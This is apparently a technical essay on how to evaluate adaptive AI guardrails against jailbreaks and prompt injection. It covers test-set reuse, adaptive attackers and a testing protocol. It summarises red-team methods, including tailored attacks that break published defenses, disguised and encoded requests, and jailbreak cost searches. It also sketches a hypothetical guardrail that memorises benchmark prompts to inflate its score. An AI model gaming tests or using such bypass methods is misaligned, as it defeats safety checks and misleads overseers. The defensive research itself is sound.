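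They also proved that with k submissions and n test items, the published best score is within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, whatever strategy the developer uses. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 prompts, their explicit formula gives a margin of error of about 16 points at 95% confidence. The corresponding limit for exact scores is about 68 points. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to make the error shrink faster as the test set grows. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many prompts with the randomized version and eight times as many with the original, ignoring logarithmic factors.

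Operators who don't want to choose a margin can use a version that calculates one from how often the new submission and the current best disagree. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.6 points if the two guardrails disagree on 4% of them and about 1.3 points if they disagree on 18%.

The Ladder seems to do honest participants little harm. When Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the rankings of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions, only a few places in the top ten changed. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this test doesn't show how much protection the Ladder gives in practice.

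### The Generic Holdout

Whoever decides whether to release a version may need to know only whether it is good enough. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose telling the developer only "pass" or "fail", and retiring the holdout after a small number of passes.

The simplest case, in which the gatekeeper stops at the first pass, shows why this works. Until then, the developer hears only "fail". The developer could have written the whole list of candidates in advance by assuming each one would fail, so the holdout did not influence the list. The small penalty for questions chosen in advance therefore applies.

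More generally, suppose the developer submits up to s versions and stops after k passes. If each test has at most a probability p of passing a version that is not good enough, the probability that any such version passes is at most

sᵏ × p

For example, a gatekeeper with 1,000 prompts may want to approve only versions whose true accuracy is above 90%, with at most a 5% risk of approving any that fall short. A single version tested once must score about 91.6%. The pass mark rises to about 93% if the developer may try 100 versions and stops at the first pass, and to about 95% if the developer may continue until three have passed.

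A developer can therefore fail many times while using up little of the test set, but each pass uses up much more. The test doesn't show why a version failed, so the developer has to find the reason on separate development data. A passing version's score would also be biased upward, because some versions pass partly by luck. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping one more holdout to measure the versions that pass.

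### The cost of reporting more than one number

Buyers of guardrails need the false positive rate as well as the attack success rate, and many would like a score for each attack family. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this extra detail can make a benchmark much less reusable.

A leaderboard that lets users choose how to weight missed attacks and false positives can reveal more about its test set than one with fixed weights, because more submissions can rank first under some weighting. Suppose one guardrail misses 10% of attacks and blocks 90% of harmless prompts, a second misses 40% of attacks and blocks 40% of harmless prompts, and a third misses 90% of attacks and blocks 10% of harmless prompts. If the leaderboard weights both errors equally, the third guardrail doesn't beat the second, so the operator publishes nothing new. If users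 choose the weights, the third is the best for anyone who cares only about false positives, so the operator publishes its result and the developer learns something new about the test.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test items an operator needs to keep every such ranking accurate to a fixed margin over k submissions. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of items grows only like log k. But once there are around log k criteria, it grows like √k, the same rate as for accurately answering k adaptive questions of any kind. Between these extremes, the number of items rises exponentially with the number of criteria. The result holds even if the operator names only the winner. For 1,000 submissions, log₂ k is about ten, so a separate score for each of ten attack families might already require a large test set, though the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

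They also attacked four public benchmarks for language models. Each submission was a "router" that used a random rule to choose which of two models would answer each question. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the routers that had appeared to do well into a final router that decided by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. The other published a submission's task-by-task scores unless an earlier one had scored at least as well on every task. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out questions.

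| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. The middle column also shows that publishing only records isn't enough without a minimum margin of improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, false wins fell to 8.4% with overall scores and 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduce false wins further but hide some real improvements.

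The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

Restricting how systems are ranked makes a test set safer to reuse. If users can compare systems on only one criterion at a time, the worst case arises only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. A guardrail benchmark could therefore keep separate records for the lowest attack success rate and the lowest false positive rate. But a guardrail that blocks everything would have the lowest attack success rate, so at least one ranking has to combine the two errors, using weights that the operator fixes in advance.

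### Reporting the best of many versions

The procedures so far control what developers learn during a search. A correction published in May 2026 deals with the report at the end, when a team has tried many versions and wants to state how good the result is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call their method SIREN. It has four steps:

1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of versions.
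2. Take a pool of test items that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Use the first half to give each version a weight, with higher weights for higher scores. Then use the second half to calculate the weighted average score of the shortlist.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten times in their experiments, and average the results.

SIREN was tested on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law, using 11 open models and two automated ways of searching for better prompts. The usual practice is to score every version of the prompt on the whole pool of questions and report the highest score. Averaged within each combination of subject and search method, these scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's results were within 0.2 points of it.

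Most of that difference, however, is a real difference in performance, not inflation. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture, and the weights are nearly equal at the setting used. A version that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The mixture is therefore close to an average of the shortlist, and the best version is better than that average.

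A simpler method in the same experiments estimates the inflation better. It picks the single best version on one half of the pool, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over repeated splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest scores on the whole pool, and the gap is a rough estimate of how much luck raised the winner's score. This method is probably the better choice for a gatekeeper who will release one version rather than a random mixture.

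Neither method makes the pool reusable. SIREN's guarantee applies only once the search is over. If the team sees the result, resumes the search and reports from the same pool again, the pool will have influenced the new shortlist.

### Tests that allow checking after every result

Gatekeepers often want to stop a comparison as soon as the new version looks clearly better or worse. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way, because each extra look adds another chance of a false positive. If the gatekeeper checks a 5% test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of approving a version that is no better rises to about 19%.

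An anytime-valid test, such as the PACE rule described earlier, keeps its error rate however often the gatekeeper checks. PACE's running total behaves like the money of a gambler who bets on the new version. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the versions are equally good, these average to 1, so each bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, the total PACE requires for acceptance.

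The 5% applies to a single comparison. If a developer submits 100 versions that are no better than the current one, this rule could accept up to five of them on average. The bets are also fair only if the questions had no influence on the new version. If the developer chose a version because of earlier results on the same questions, that version has an advantage on them even if it is no better in general. Anytime-valid tests let a gatekeeper check repeatedly as new data arrives, but they don't make it safe to reuse old data. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to sequential tests in general.

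### Accepting a long series of updates

A company that updates its guardrail every few weeks would soon use up a holdout that allows only three passes. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed a procedure called REUSE for this situation. In each round, the developer submits up to K candidates. The gatekeeper compares each with the current version on the same hidden test and announces only which candidate, if any, will replace that version.

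The comparison looks only at prompts on which the two versions differ. If there are M of these and the candidate is right on w of them, the gatekeeper calculates how likely a fair coin is to land heads at least w times in M flips. The candidate passes if that probability is below a limit, which gets stricter as the process continues. For round t, after p accepted updates, the total error allowance for each candidate is

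α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the accepted risk of even one false improvement over the whole process, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an accepted update. Together with the powers of K, this counts every history of decisions that the developer could have seen. Since the developer learns nothing else from the test, each history leads to a fixed set of candidates, and the allowances for all of them add up to at most α.

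Suppose α is 5%, K is 8, and the gatekeeper uses half of each allowance for this test and half for estimating the size of the improvement. In the first round, a candidate that differs from the current version on 100 prompts must be right on at least 67 of them. In round 100, after three accepted updates, it must be right on at least 89, or 85 if the developer chose one candidate on separate data before each round. Some rise in the pass mark is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of such rules, a developer who sees only the decisions can eventually get a false improvement accepted if the pass mark rises too slowly.

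REUSE was tested on a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the whole process was repeated 30 times. The table shows results with 2,000 test items. An update counts as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate items.

| Acceptance rule | True improvement | Updates accepted per run | False updates in 30 runs |
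|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.0 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.5 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally over all possible tests | 2.4 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.0 points | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE avoided false updates without losing progress, probably because its limit is much looser in the early rounds than the equally divided one. But accepting the highest score produced an equally good program in the end and overstated the total improvement by only about 0.4 points. In this experiment, the main benefit of REUSE was a record in which each accepted update was a real improvement. That could matter more for a guardrail, where a false update may open a gap that attackers find before the next update closes it.

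### When the guardrail can read the test

These procedures all control what the operator reports after a test, but none protects test items that the guardrail can read and store.

Suppose an adaptive guardrail blocks 70% of the prompts in a red-team benchmark, which contains only attacks. During the test it saves every prompt and adds it to a blocklist, so on the second run it blocks 100%. It may still block only 70% of new attacks. Under the Ladder's rule, the operator would publish the 100% as a new record, because the improvement is far above any margin. The guardrail also passes the Generic Holdout. REUSE accepts the new version because it is right on every prompt where the two versions differ. Thresholdout also reports a score near 100%, whether or not the guardrail does equally well on its training data.

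These procedures treat a large gain on the test as good evidence of a general gain. This is reasonable only while little information about the test has leaked, so the operator has to control access to the prompts.

### Rules for a shared red-team benchmark

**The prompts should be kept secret as well as the answers.** In the Kaggle contests that Blum and Hardt describe, contestants received the test items but not their labels. Hiding only the labels gives little protection in a red-team benchmark, because a developer can assume that most prompts are attacks. If the developer hosts the guardrail, its servers also receive every prompt during the first test. The operator can instead run a frozen snapshot on its own machines, with no network access, and delete it afterward. If the developer won't allow that, the operator should treat the prompts as exposed after one run.

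**Submission limits should apply to whole organizations.** With exact scores on 1,000 prompts, the coin-flip construction gains about 5 points after 25 submissions. With 10,000 prompts, the same gain takes about 250 submissions. Honest developers will inflate their scores much less, but these numbers are a reasonable starting point for a limit. The limit should cover everyone who shares results, because a team with several accounts can combine what it learns from each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

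**A margin is needed as well as rounding.** Blum and Hardt show that the coin-flip attack still works when the rounding error is no larger than 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 prompts. Rounding scores to the nearest whole percent therefore doesn't stop it. Publishing a score only when it improves by more than a set margin gives much more protection, and publishing only a pass or fail result reveals even less. The operator can publish detailed results for each prompt once the set is no longer in use.

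LiveBench, one of the benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination. A red-team benchmark should do the same, and should also replace prompts whenever a budget runs out or a system that can learn has read them. Replacing the exposed prompts is enough for a claim about new requests in known attack families. For a first-contact score, the operator has to retire the whole family, because one exposed prompt can reveal the template.

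New prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, as researchers found when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. An operator can check this by running both sets on a few frozen guardrails that never had access to either. If their scores are 3 points lower on the new set and another guardrail's score is 12 points lower, about 9 of those 12 points need another explanation, such as exposure to the old prompts.

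**The protection depends on the number of prompt families.** The guarantees above assume independent test items, so for a benchmark with 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, n may be closer to 20 than to 1,000. No rule for releasing scores can correct that. Adding new families helps more than adding prompts to existing ones.

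## What changes when the attacker responds to the defense?

The rules for reusing a test set assume that the attacks stay the same regardless of the guardrail. Real attackers notice what gets blocked and change what they try next, so a guardrail partly determines which attacks it will face.

### What a recorded stream leaves out

To compare two guardrails, an operator might record a month of attacks on guardrail A and replay them against guardrail B. Suppose A misses half of all role-play attacks, so attackers use only role-play all month. B blocks every role-play attack but misses every request written in a cipher. On the recorded attacks, the attack success rate is 50% for A and 0% for B. If the operator had deployed B, attackers would probably have found the cipher weakness before long, and B could have done worse than A. The replay doesn't test for this weakness because the recorded attacks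 include no ciphers.

A replay can also be too harsh on B, because the recording includes refined prompts that attackers wrote after A let their early ones through. If B had blocked those early attempts, some attackers might have given up.

The recording still accurately shows how A performed that month. The problem arises only when someone uses it to score a guardrail that wasn't running then, including an updated version of A.

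### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Online learning theory, which studies systems that learn from the results of a series of choices, has a precise version of this problem. It usually measures a learner by its regret, or how much more it lost than the best single choice would have lost. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this definition loses much of its meaning when an opponent reacts to the learner, and proposed "policy regret" instead.

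Let xₜ be the guardrail that a company deploys in round t, and let fₜ be its loss in that round. The loss can depend on every guardrail deployed so far, because attackers have learned from all of them. The two definitions are:

Ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

A second round of attacks can reveal a difference between two guardrails that doesn't show in the first. Guardrails A and B both block every attack in round 1, but A tells users which rule they broke and B sends a fixed refusal. Attackers use A's explanations to work out a technique that gets past both guardrails in round 2, but they find no such technique without the explanations.

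| Round 1 | Round 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |

A company that deploys A twice loses 1. We calculate its ordinary regret by swapping in B one round at a time and leaving the attackers' knowledge unchanged. B would also have lost 1 in round 2, because the attackers had already learned from A, so ordinary regret is zero. Policy regret compares the company with one that used B from the start and lost nothing, so it is 1. If the technique keeps working through round 1,000, ordinary regret is still zero and policy regret is 999.

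Replaying a recorded stream of attacks, like ordinary regret, measures how B would have done against attackers who were responding to A. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even get low regret by making its competitors perform badly. A guardrail would do this if attackers learned a universal technique from it, because every competitor would also fail on the recorded attacks.

They prove that if the opponent can remember everything, no learner can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent in their proof, like the attackers above, reacts only to the first choice. Such a guarantee is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The learner then keeps each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and learns from the batch's average loss. Only the first m rounds of each batch still reflect earlier choices.

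With this protection, a method whose ordinary regret grows like √T over T rounds has a policy regret that grows faster, like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 460 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds. For guardrails, the result suggests leaving each version in place long enough for attackers to react before judging it. But jailbreaks can stay on public websites for years, so attackers may remember them for longer than any practical batch lasts.

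### Why a larger holdout doesn't help

Holdout guarantees assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution. If attackers respond to the defense, each guardrail faces its own distribution of attacks. A holdout drawn from attacks on guardrail A estimates how often guardrail B fails against those attacks, but the operator needs to know how often B will fail against attacks aimed at B.

B misses 2% of 10,000 recorded attacks, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If attackers then switch to a technique that B misses 60% of the time, their success rate will be 60%. Recording a million attacks instead would only have made the 2% estimate more precise.

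Procedures for safe reuse, such as Thresholdout and the Ladder, don't solve this either, because they also assume a fixed population of attacks. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains that online learning theory doesn't require a fixed distribution. But the theory's usual guarantees limit ordinary regret, which according to the paper has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

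### An earlier wave of adaptive defenses

Image recognition had a similar problem a few years earlier. Researchers had built classifiers that adapt to each picture at test time, by cleaning up the picture or adjusting the model, to resist small changes designed to fool them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these defenses with attacks fitted to each one. The table averages the paper's accuracy results on altered pictures, grouped by whether the underlying fixed model was already robust.

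| | Original test | Retest | Fixed model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five defenses built on a robust model | 63.8% | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| Four defenses built on a weak model | 55.1% | 13.9% | 1.9% |

None of the five defenses built on a robust model improved on it, and four made it slightly worse. The other four did better than their own fixed models, but the best of them reached only 34%, far below an ordinary robust model. The nine defenses also took between 2 and 518 times as much computation as the fixed models.

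Some of the original scores were too high because of how the test software worked. One team altered pictures to fool the fixed model, then tested the full defense on them. When an altered picture failed to fool the fixed model, the software returned the original, so most of the "attacks" on the defense were unaltered pictures. The defense scored 60.9% on this test. When Croce and colleagues always used the altered picture, even if it hadn't fooled the fixed model, the score fell to 52.2%, below the fixed model's 53.9%.

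Most of their recommendations also make sense for guardrails:

- Try the attacks that work on the fixed model, including those that narrowly failed.
- Use several kinds of attack to check that the adaptive defense really is more robust than the fixed model.
- Attack the whole defense, with full knowledge of how it works.
- If the defense behaves randomly, average over many runs or fix the random choices.
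- Design an attack for the particular defense. It should do better than a general-purpose attack, and if it doesn't, the test is probably too weak.
- Weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation.

These results show that a defense that changes during the test can look much stronger than it is until someone designs an attack specifically for it. They don't show that learning from attacks fails, because most of these defenses started fresh with each image and kept no memory of earlier attacks.

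### Later results for language models

Defenses for language models had the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defense and run with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defenses that let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks let through more than 95% of the tailored ones.

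How much the measured attack success rate rises depends on how weak the original test was. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how often several automated attacks succeeded against one defense, before and after the testers adapted the attacks to it. One attack's success rate rose from 18% to 82%, and another's rose from 75% to 82%. A tester who had used only the first attack, without adapting it, would have thought the defense fairly strong.

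Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An adaptive guardrail might learn from a long series of failed attempts before one succeeded, but these tests could not show that because the defenses they used stay fixed after release.

Training on a fixed set of attacks can produce misleading scores. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a model trained against fixed attacks quickly scored as almost perfectly harmless on the measure used in training, but did poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks. Training an attacker and a defender together produced a more robust model.

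### Training the attacker and the guardrail together

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) applies this idea to a guardrail. Its attacker keeps a pool of strategies that grew from 50 to 200 during the experiment. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker disguises harmful and harmless requests in ways meant to make the current guardrail misjudge them. The guardrail then trains on both the disguised requests and the originals. Including disguised harmless requests discourages the guardrail from treating every disguise as an attack.

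Their results for Qwen3Guard, the model they started from, show how little a fixed test can reveal. It caught 98.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when they arrived in their standard form. When the attacker could disguise each request and try up to 60 times, it got 99.7% of them past the same guardrail, after fewer than three tries on average. (A separate model checked that the disguised requests kept their harmful meaning.)

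The next table compares several ways of training the guardrail, each with the same number of examples and the same attack budget. Recall is averaged over nine public test sets.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3Guard | 84.7% |
| A fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round from an unchanging attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
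| The same, with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| An evolving attacker that ignores the guardrail's responses | 91.7% |
| An evolving attacker that responds to the guardrail | 95.0% |

About half of the 5.4-point advantage over the fixed set came from making new attacks each round, since the guardrail trained against an unchanging attacker with 200 strategies reached 92.5%. The rest came from evolving the attacker alongside the guardrail. The fully trained guardrail missed half as many harmful prompts as the one trained on the fixed set.

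Qi and colleagues compare these versions only on recall, so some of the differences could come from stricter guardrails. The final version let through nearly all everyday questions but wrongly blocked 20% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, which was still better than the other guardrails they tested. The nine test sets consist of fixed prompts, so the 95.0% doesn't measure how well the guardrail would do against an attacker who keeps trying.

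### How to read a table of attackers and guardrails

Qi and colleagues studied this by saving the attacker and the guardrail at seven stages and running every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, with the guardrail's learning switched off. The attacker saved with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage.

A smaller table with invented attack success rates shows how to read such results:

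| | Early guardrail | Middle guardrail | Late guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle attacker | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| Late attacker | 80% | 65% | 40% |

The attacker is the same across each row, so the fall from left to right measures the guardrail's progress. The guardrail is the same down each column, so the rise from top to bottom measures the attacker's progress. The diagonal, which pairs each guardrail with the attacker of its own time, stays at 40%. Someone who saw only the diagonal would think nothing had changed, although both sides had improved a lot.

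A falling diagonal is also ambiguous, because the guardrail may have become stronger or the attacker may have stopped finding new ideas. The lower left corner, which includes the 84%, is most useful to an operator considering whether to delay updates, because it shows what happens when attackers keep improving and the guardrail doesn't.

### Why an attacker from the training loop is not an independent test

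A guardrail that trains on one attacker's output learns the patterns in that attacker's attacks. If the attacker then succeeds less often, the guardrail may have become more robust to attacks in general, or it may only have learned to recognize those patterns.

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains an attacker and a language model against each other. The attacker succeeded on 73% of harmful requests at first, but on only 7% against the final model. But when Qi and colleagues later ran their own attacker against the released model, it succeeded on 92%. It also succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three models from another project that had trained attackers and defenders together.

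The 7% and 92% figures come from tests with different requests, judges and attack budgets. Wang and colleagues allowed eight tries per request, while the outside attacker had up to 60. If eight independent tries succeed on 7% of requests, 60 tries of the same quality would succeed on at most about 42%, so the larger budget alone probably can't explain the gap. Qi and colleagues had an interest in showing that their attacker was strong, but successful attacks are hard to dismiss on those grounds.

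The DARWIN guardrail needs the same kind of test. Qi and colleagues don't report how it does against a responsive attacker from outside their loop. They did withhold some attack families from both the attacker and the guardrail, and tested the guardrail on a fixed set of attacks made from 30 strategies in those families. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% at the 50-strategy stage to 26% at the end. When the attacker's pool stayed at 50 strategies, 49% still got through.

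This is some of the best evidence that an adaptive guardrail can learn something useful about attack families it hasn't trained on. Its main limits are that Qwen3Guard may have seen similar attacks in its original training and that the number of withheld families isn't stated. The attacks also didn't change in response to the guardrail, so the 26% is the success rate of a single try. If tries were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed 95% of the time. Real tries at the same request tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 26%.

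OpenAI faces the same question on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trains against many defending models at once, so that it doesn't just learn the quirks of one. OpenAI used it both to train GPT-5.6 and to measure that model's robustness, so a good score against GPT-Red is weaker evidence than a good score against an attacker that played no part in the training. The researchers also test on unfamiliar kinds of attack, and say that robustness remains "far from solved".

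### Attacker cost as a measure

If a determined attacker can eventually break almost any defense, the attack success rate depends heavily on how long the tester keeps trying. Testers can instead estimate how much an attacker must spend to succeed. FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 does this for whole AI systems, including any guardrails their developers use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method.

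They started from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million jailbreaks. From these they drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested the jailbreaks in three stages:

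1. Try each jailbreak on eight requests per domain, and keep it for that domain if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining ones on all 72 requests. A jailbreak counts as universal in that domain if it works on at least 75%.

The table shows how many jailbreaks were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert choices | Average cost per random find |
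|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly describes the $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5. Under the technical report's definition, the jailbreak has to work in only one domain. The random search found no jailbreak that was universal in biology.

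The costs in the table also come from two different calculations. The first two are averages, equal to the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $14,200 comes from a more detailed model of an attacker who stops at the first confirmed success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

The model also corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. By this calculation, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 in each of the four domains where the search found any. The gap between Grok and the two strongest systems is then about 70- to 140-fold, rather than the 245-fold gap in the table. The ranking stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

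The $14,200 is a lower limit that depends on how many jailbreaks were tested. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such jailbreaks do. If 10,000 were tested and none worked, the $14,200 lower limit would rise about tenfold, even though the system would be no safer.

The automated judge probably made the counts too low. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The zero counts are more credible than these error rates suggest, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

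The estimated cost of an attack depends on how skilled the attacker is assumed to be. The expert's choices were universal 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so a skilled attacker would probably pay much less, not counting their time. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that repeatedly adjusts an attack to the target's responses, because they cost too much to run across the whole test. The leaderboard therefore estimates the cost of searching through known techniques, not what an attacker who adapts to those responses would pay. It also doesn't score refusals of harmless requests.

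Measuring an adaptive guardrail requires the cost of continued access as well as the cost of the first successful attack. If a jailbreak costs $300 to find and works for 30 days, the attacker pays $10 per day of access. If a jailbreak for another guardrail costs $100 but is blocked after a day, continued access costs $100 per day. The second guardrail is cheaper to break once, but continued access costs ten times as much. Which figure matters depends on the harm. Someone running a long fraud campaign needs continued access, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need to get through only once.

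## How should an adaptive guardrail be tested?

A test of an adaptive guardrail should measure how well it stops attacks now and, separately, how quickly it learns to stop new ones. An average score over the whole test stream mixes the two, so the protocol described here uses separate data to measure each. As a running example, suppose a tester has attacks from 40 families and harmless prompts in the same formats.

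### Fix the claim

The tester first writes down the claim that the score should support, such as "After three months of learning, version 12 blocks at least 90% of single attempts in most attack families it has never encountered, and wrongly blocks at most 2% of harmless prompts in the same formats." This claim determines what data the test needs. Writing it first also stops anyone from choosing the most flattering claim after seeing the results.

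The tester should also decide at this stage which attacks count as one family. Attacks that share a technique or template belong in the same family. An attack that combines two techniques, such as a cipher inside a role-play, links two families, so the tester either keeps both families on the same side of every split or drops the combined attack.

### Split by family, source and date

Each family should serve only one purpose. In the example, the tester might put 20 families in the attack stream, use five for tuning and five for release decisions, and keep the remaining ten unused until the final report.

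In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small classifier to recognize prompt injections and got 100% accuracy when the test prompts were a random sample of the data. When three attack types were left out of training, accuracy was 75.5% on a test in which those types made up 60% of the attacks. Calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66% on that test. The classifier still caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even with new wording, but only 18% of the attacks that hid their text with encodings such as Base64. Training on a quarter of the data gave about the same accuracy, so the problem was the missing attack types rather than too little data.

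Prompts from one source also share features that have nothing to do with harm. Fomin found an 8.4-point gap in AUROC between random splits and tests on an unseen dataset for a classifier built on one language model, and gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset often revealed whether the prompt was an attack. Testers should therefore keep whole sources out of the training data and, where possible, take attacks and harmless prompts from the same sources.

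The harmful requests also need to be split between sets, because a guardrail with a memory might recognize a familiar request inside an unfamiliar template. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, assigns attacks to sets by payload, the part that does the damage, so no payload appears in more than one set.

Finally, the sealed families should be ones discovered after the guardrail's training data ended. A split by date is hard to manipulate, but old and new attacks may also differ in other ways. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a defense whose prompts were final before four of the eleven attacks existed. All four late attacks used images, while five of the seven earlier ones used text, so a difference in the defense's results between early and late attacks could have come from the format.

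### Remove near-duplicates

If a prompt in the sealed set nearly copies one from the stream, it tests the guardrail's memory. The tester should compare prompts across sets for exact matches (ignoring case and spacing), shared wording, and similar meaning. Decoding encoded prompts first also helps, because the same request looks completely different in Base64.

Simple checks miss some overlaps between datasets. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) checked for exact text matches, which left eight pairs across their sets that differed only in case or spacing. Before one experiment, they removed 7,598 training conversations whose prompt matched a test item. Other test items remained in the training data because they appeared in turns that the check did not cover.

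Even with near-duplicates removed, a test on known attack families doesn't measure how a guardrail handles new ones. In Akhi's random split, 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. But in a later experiment, a classifier that had seen a few examples of an attack type did equally well on templates that shared no parts with those examples.

Duplicates within the attack stream should stay if real attackers would send them. Deleting them would make the stream average less realistic.

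### Keep tuning, release and reporting apart

Developers can use the tuning families as often as they like. They use the release families to decide whether to ship an update, and the final families to calculate the published score. These two sets are separate because a score used to choose a version tends to be too high.

Thresholdout, the Ladder and anytime-valid tests can make the release set last longer. The final set needs a stricter rule, which is to report its result whatever it is. If developers change the guardrail in response to a poor result on the final set, its ten families become tuning data, and the next report needs new ones.

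### Log each verdict before the guardrail learns

The tester records the guardrail's verdict and numerical score for each prompt in the stream before the guardrail learns from that prompt. Each entry should also include the guardrail version, the attack family, whether the guardrail or the main model refused, and when the feedback arrived. The tester should provide feedback with the delays, gaps and errors expected in real use.

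This log is enough to calculate the stream average, the result for the first attack in each family, and the number of attacks that got through before the guardrail adapted. A tester who saves only the stream average can't recover the other two.

### Score frozen copies

The tester copies the guardrail at times fixed in advance and switches off everything that could change the copy, including weight updates, writes to memory, automatic threshold changes and queued updates. The copy can still read its memory, because the memory is part of what the guardrail has learned. A simple check is to run the same prompts in two orders. If the verdicts differ and the guardrail doesn't behave randomly, the copy is still learning.

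The tester runs each copy on three groups of prompts:

- new attacks from the 20 stream families,
- attacks from the ten sealed families,
- harmless prompts in the formats of both.

The tester then deletes the copy and its logs, since a prompt left in a log could end up in the next round of training. The developers should not see any results from the sealed families until the stream is over. Otherwise they could use those results to adjust the guardrail between copies, even though the guardrail never learned from the sealed prompts.

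Testers should save the first copy before the stream starts. If the guardrail blocks 80% of sealed attacks at the end, learning may have added 60 percentage points or none, and only the starting score shows which. Copies saved partway through show whether further learning kept helping. When Zhao and colleagues scored successive copies of an agent over a stream of 800 tasks in a simulated household, the agent fixed some of its failures while its score on unseen tasks kept falling.

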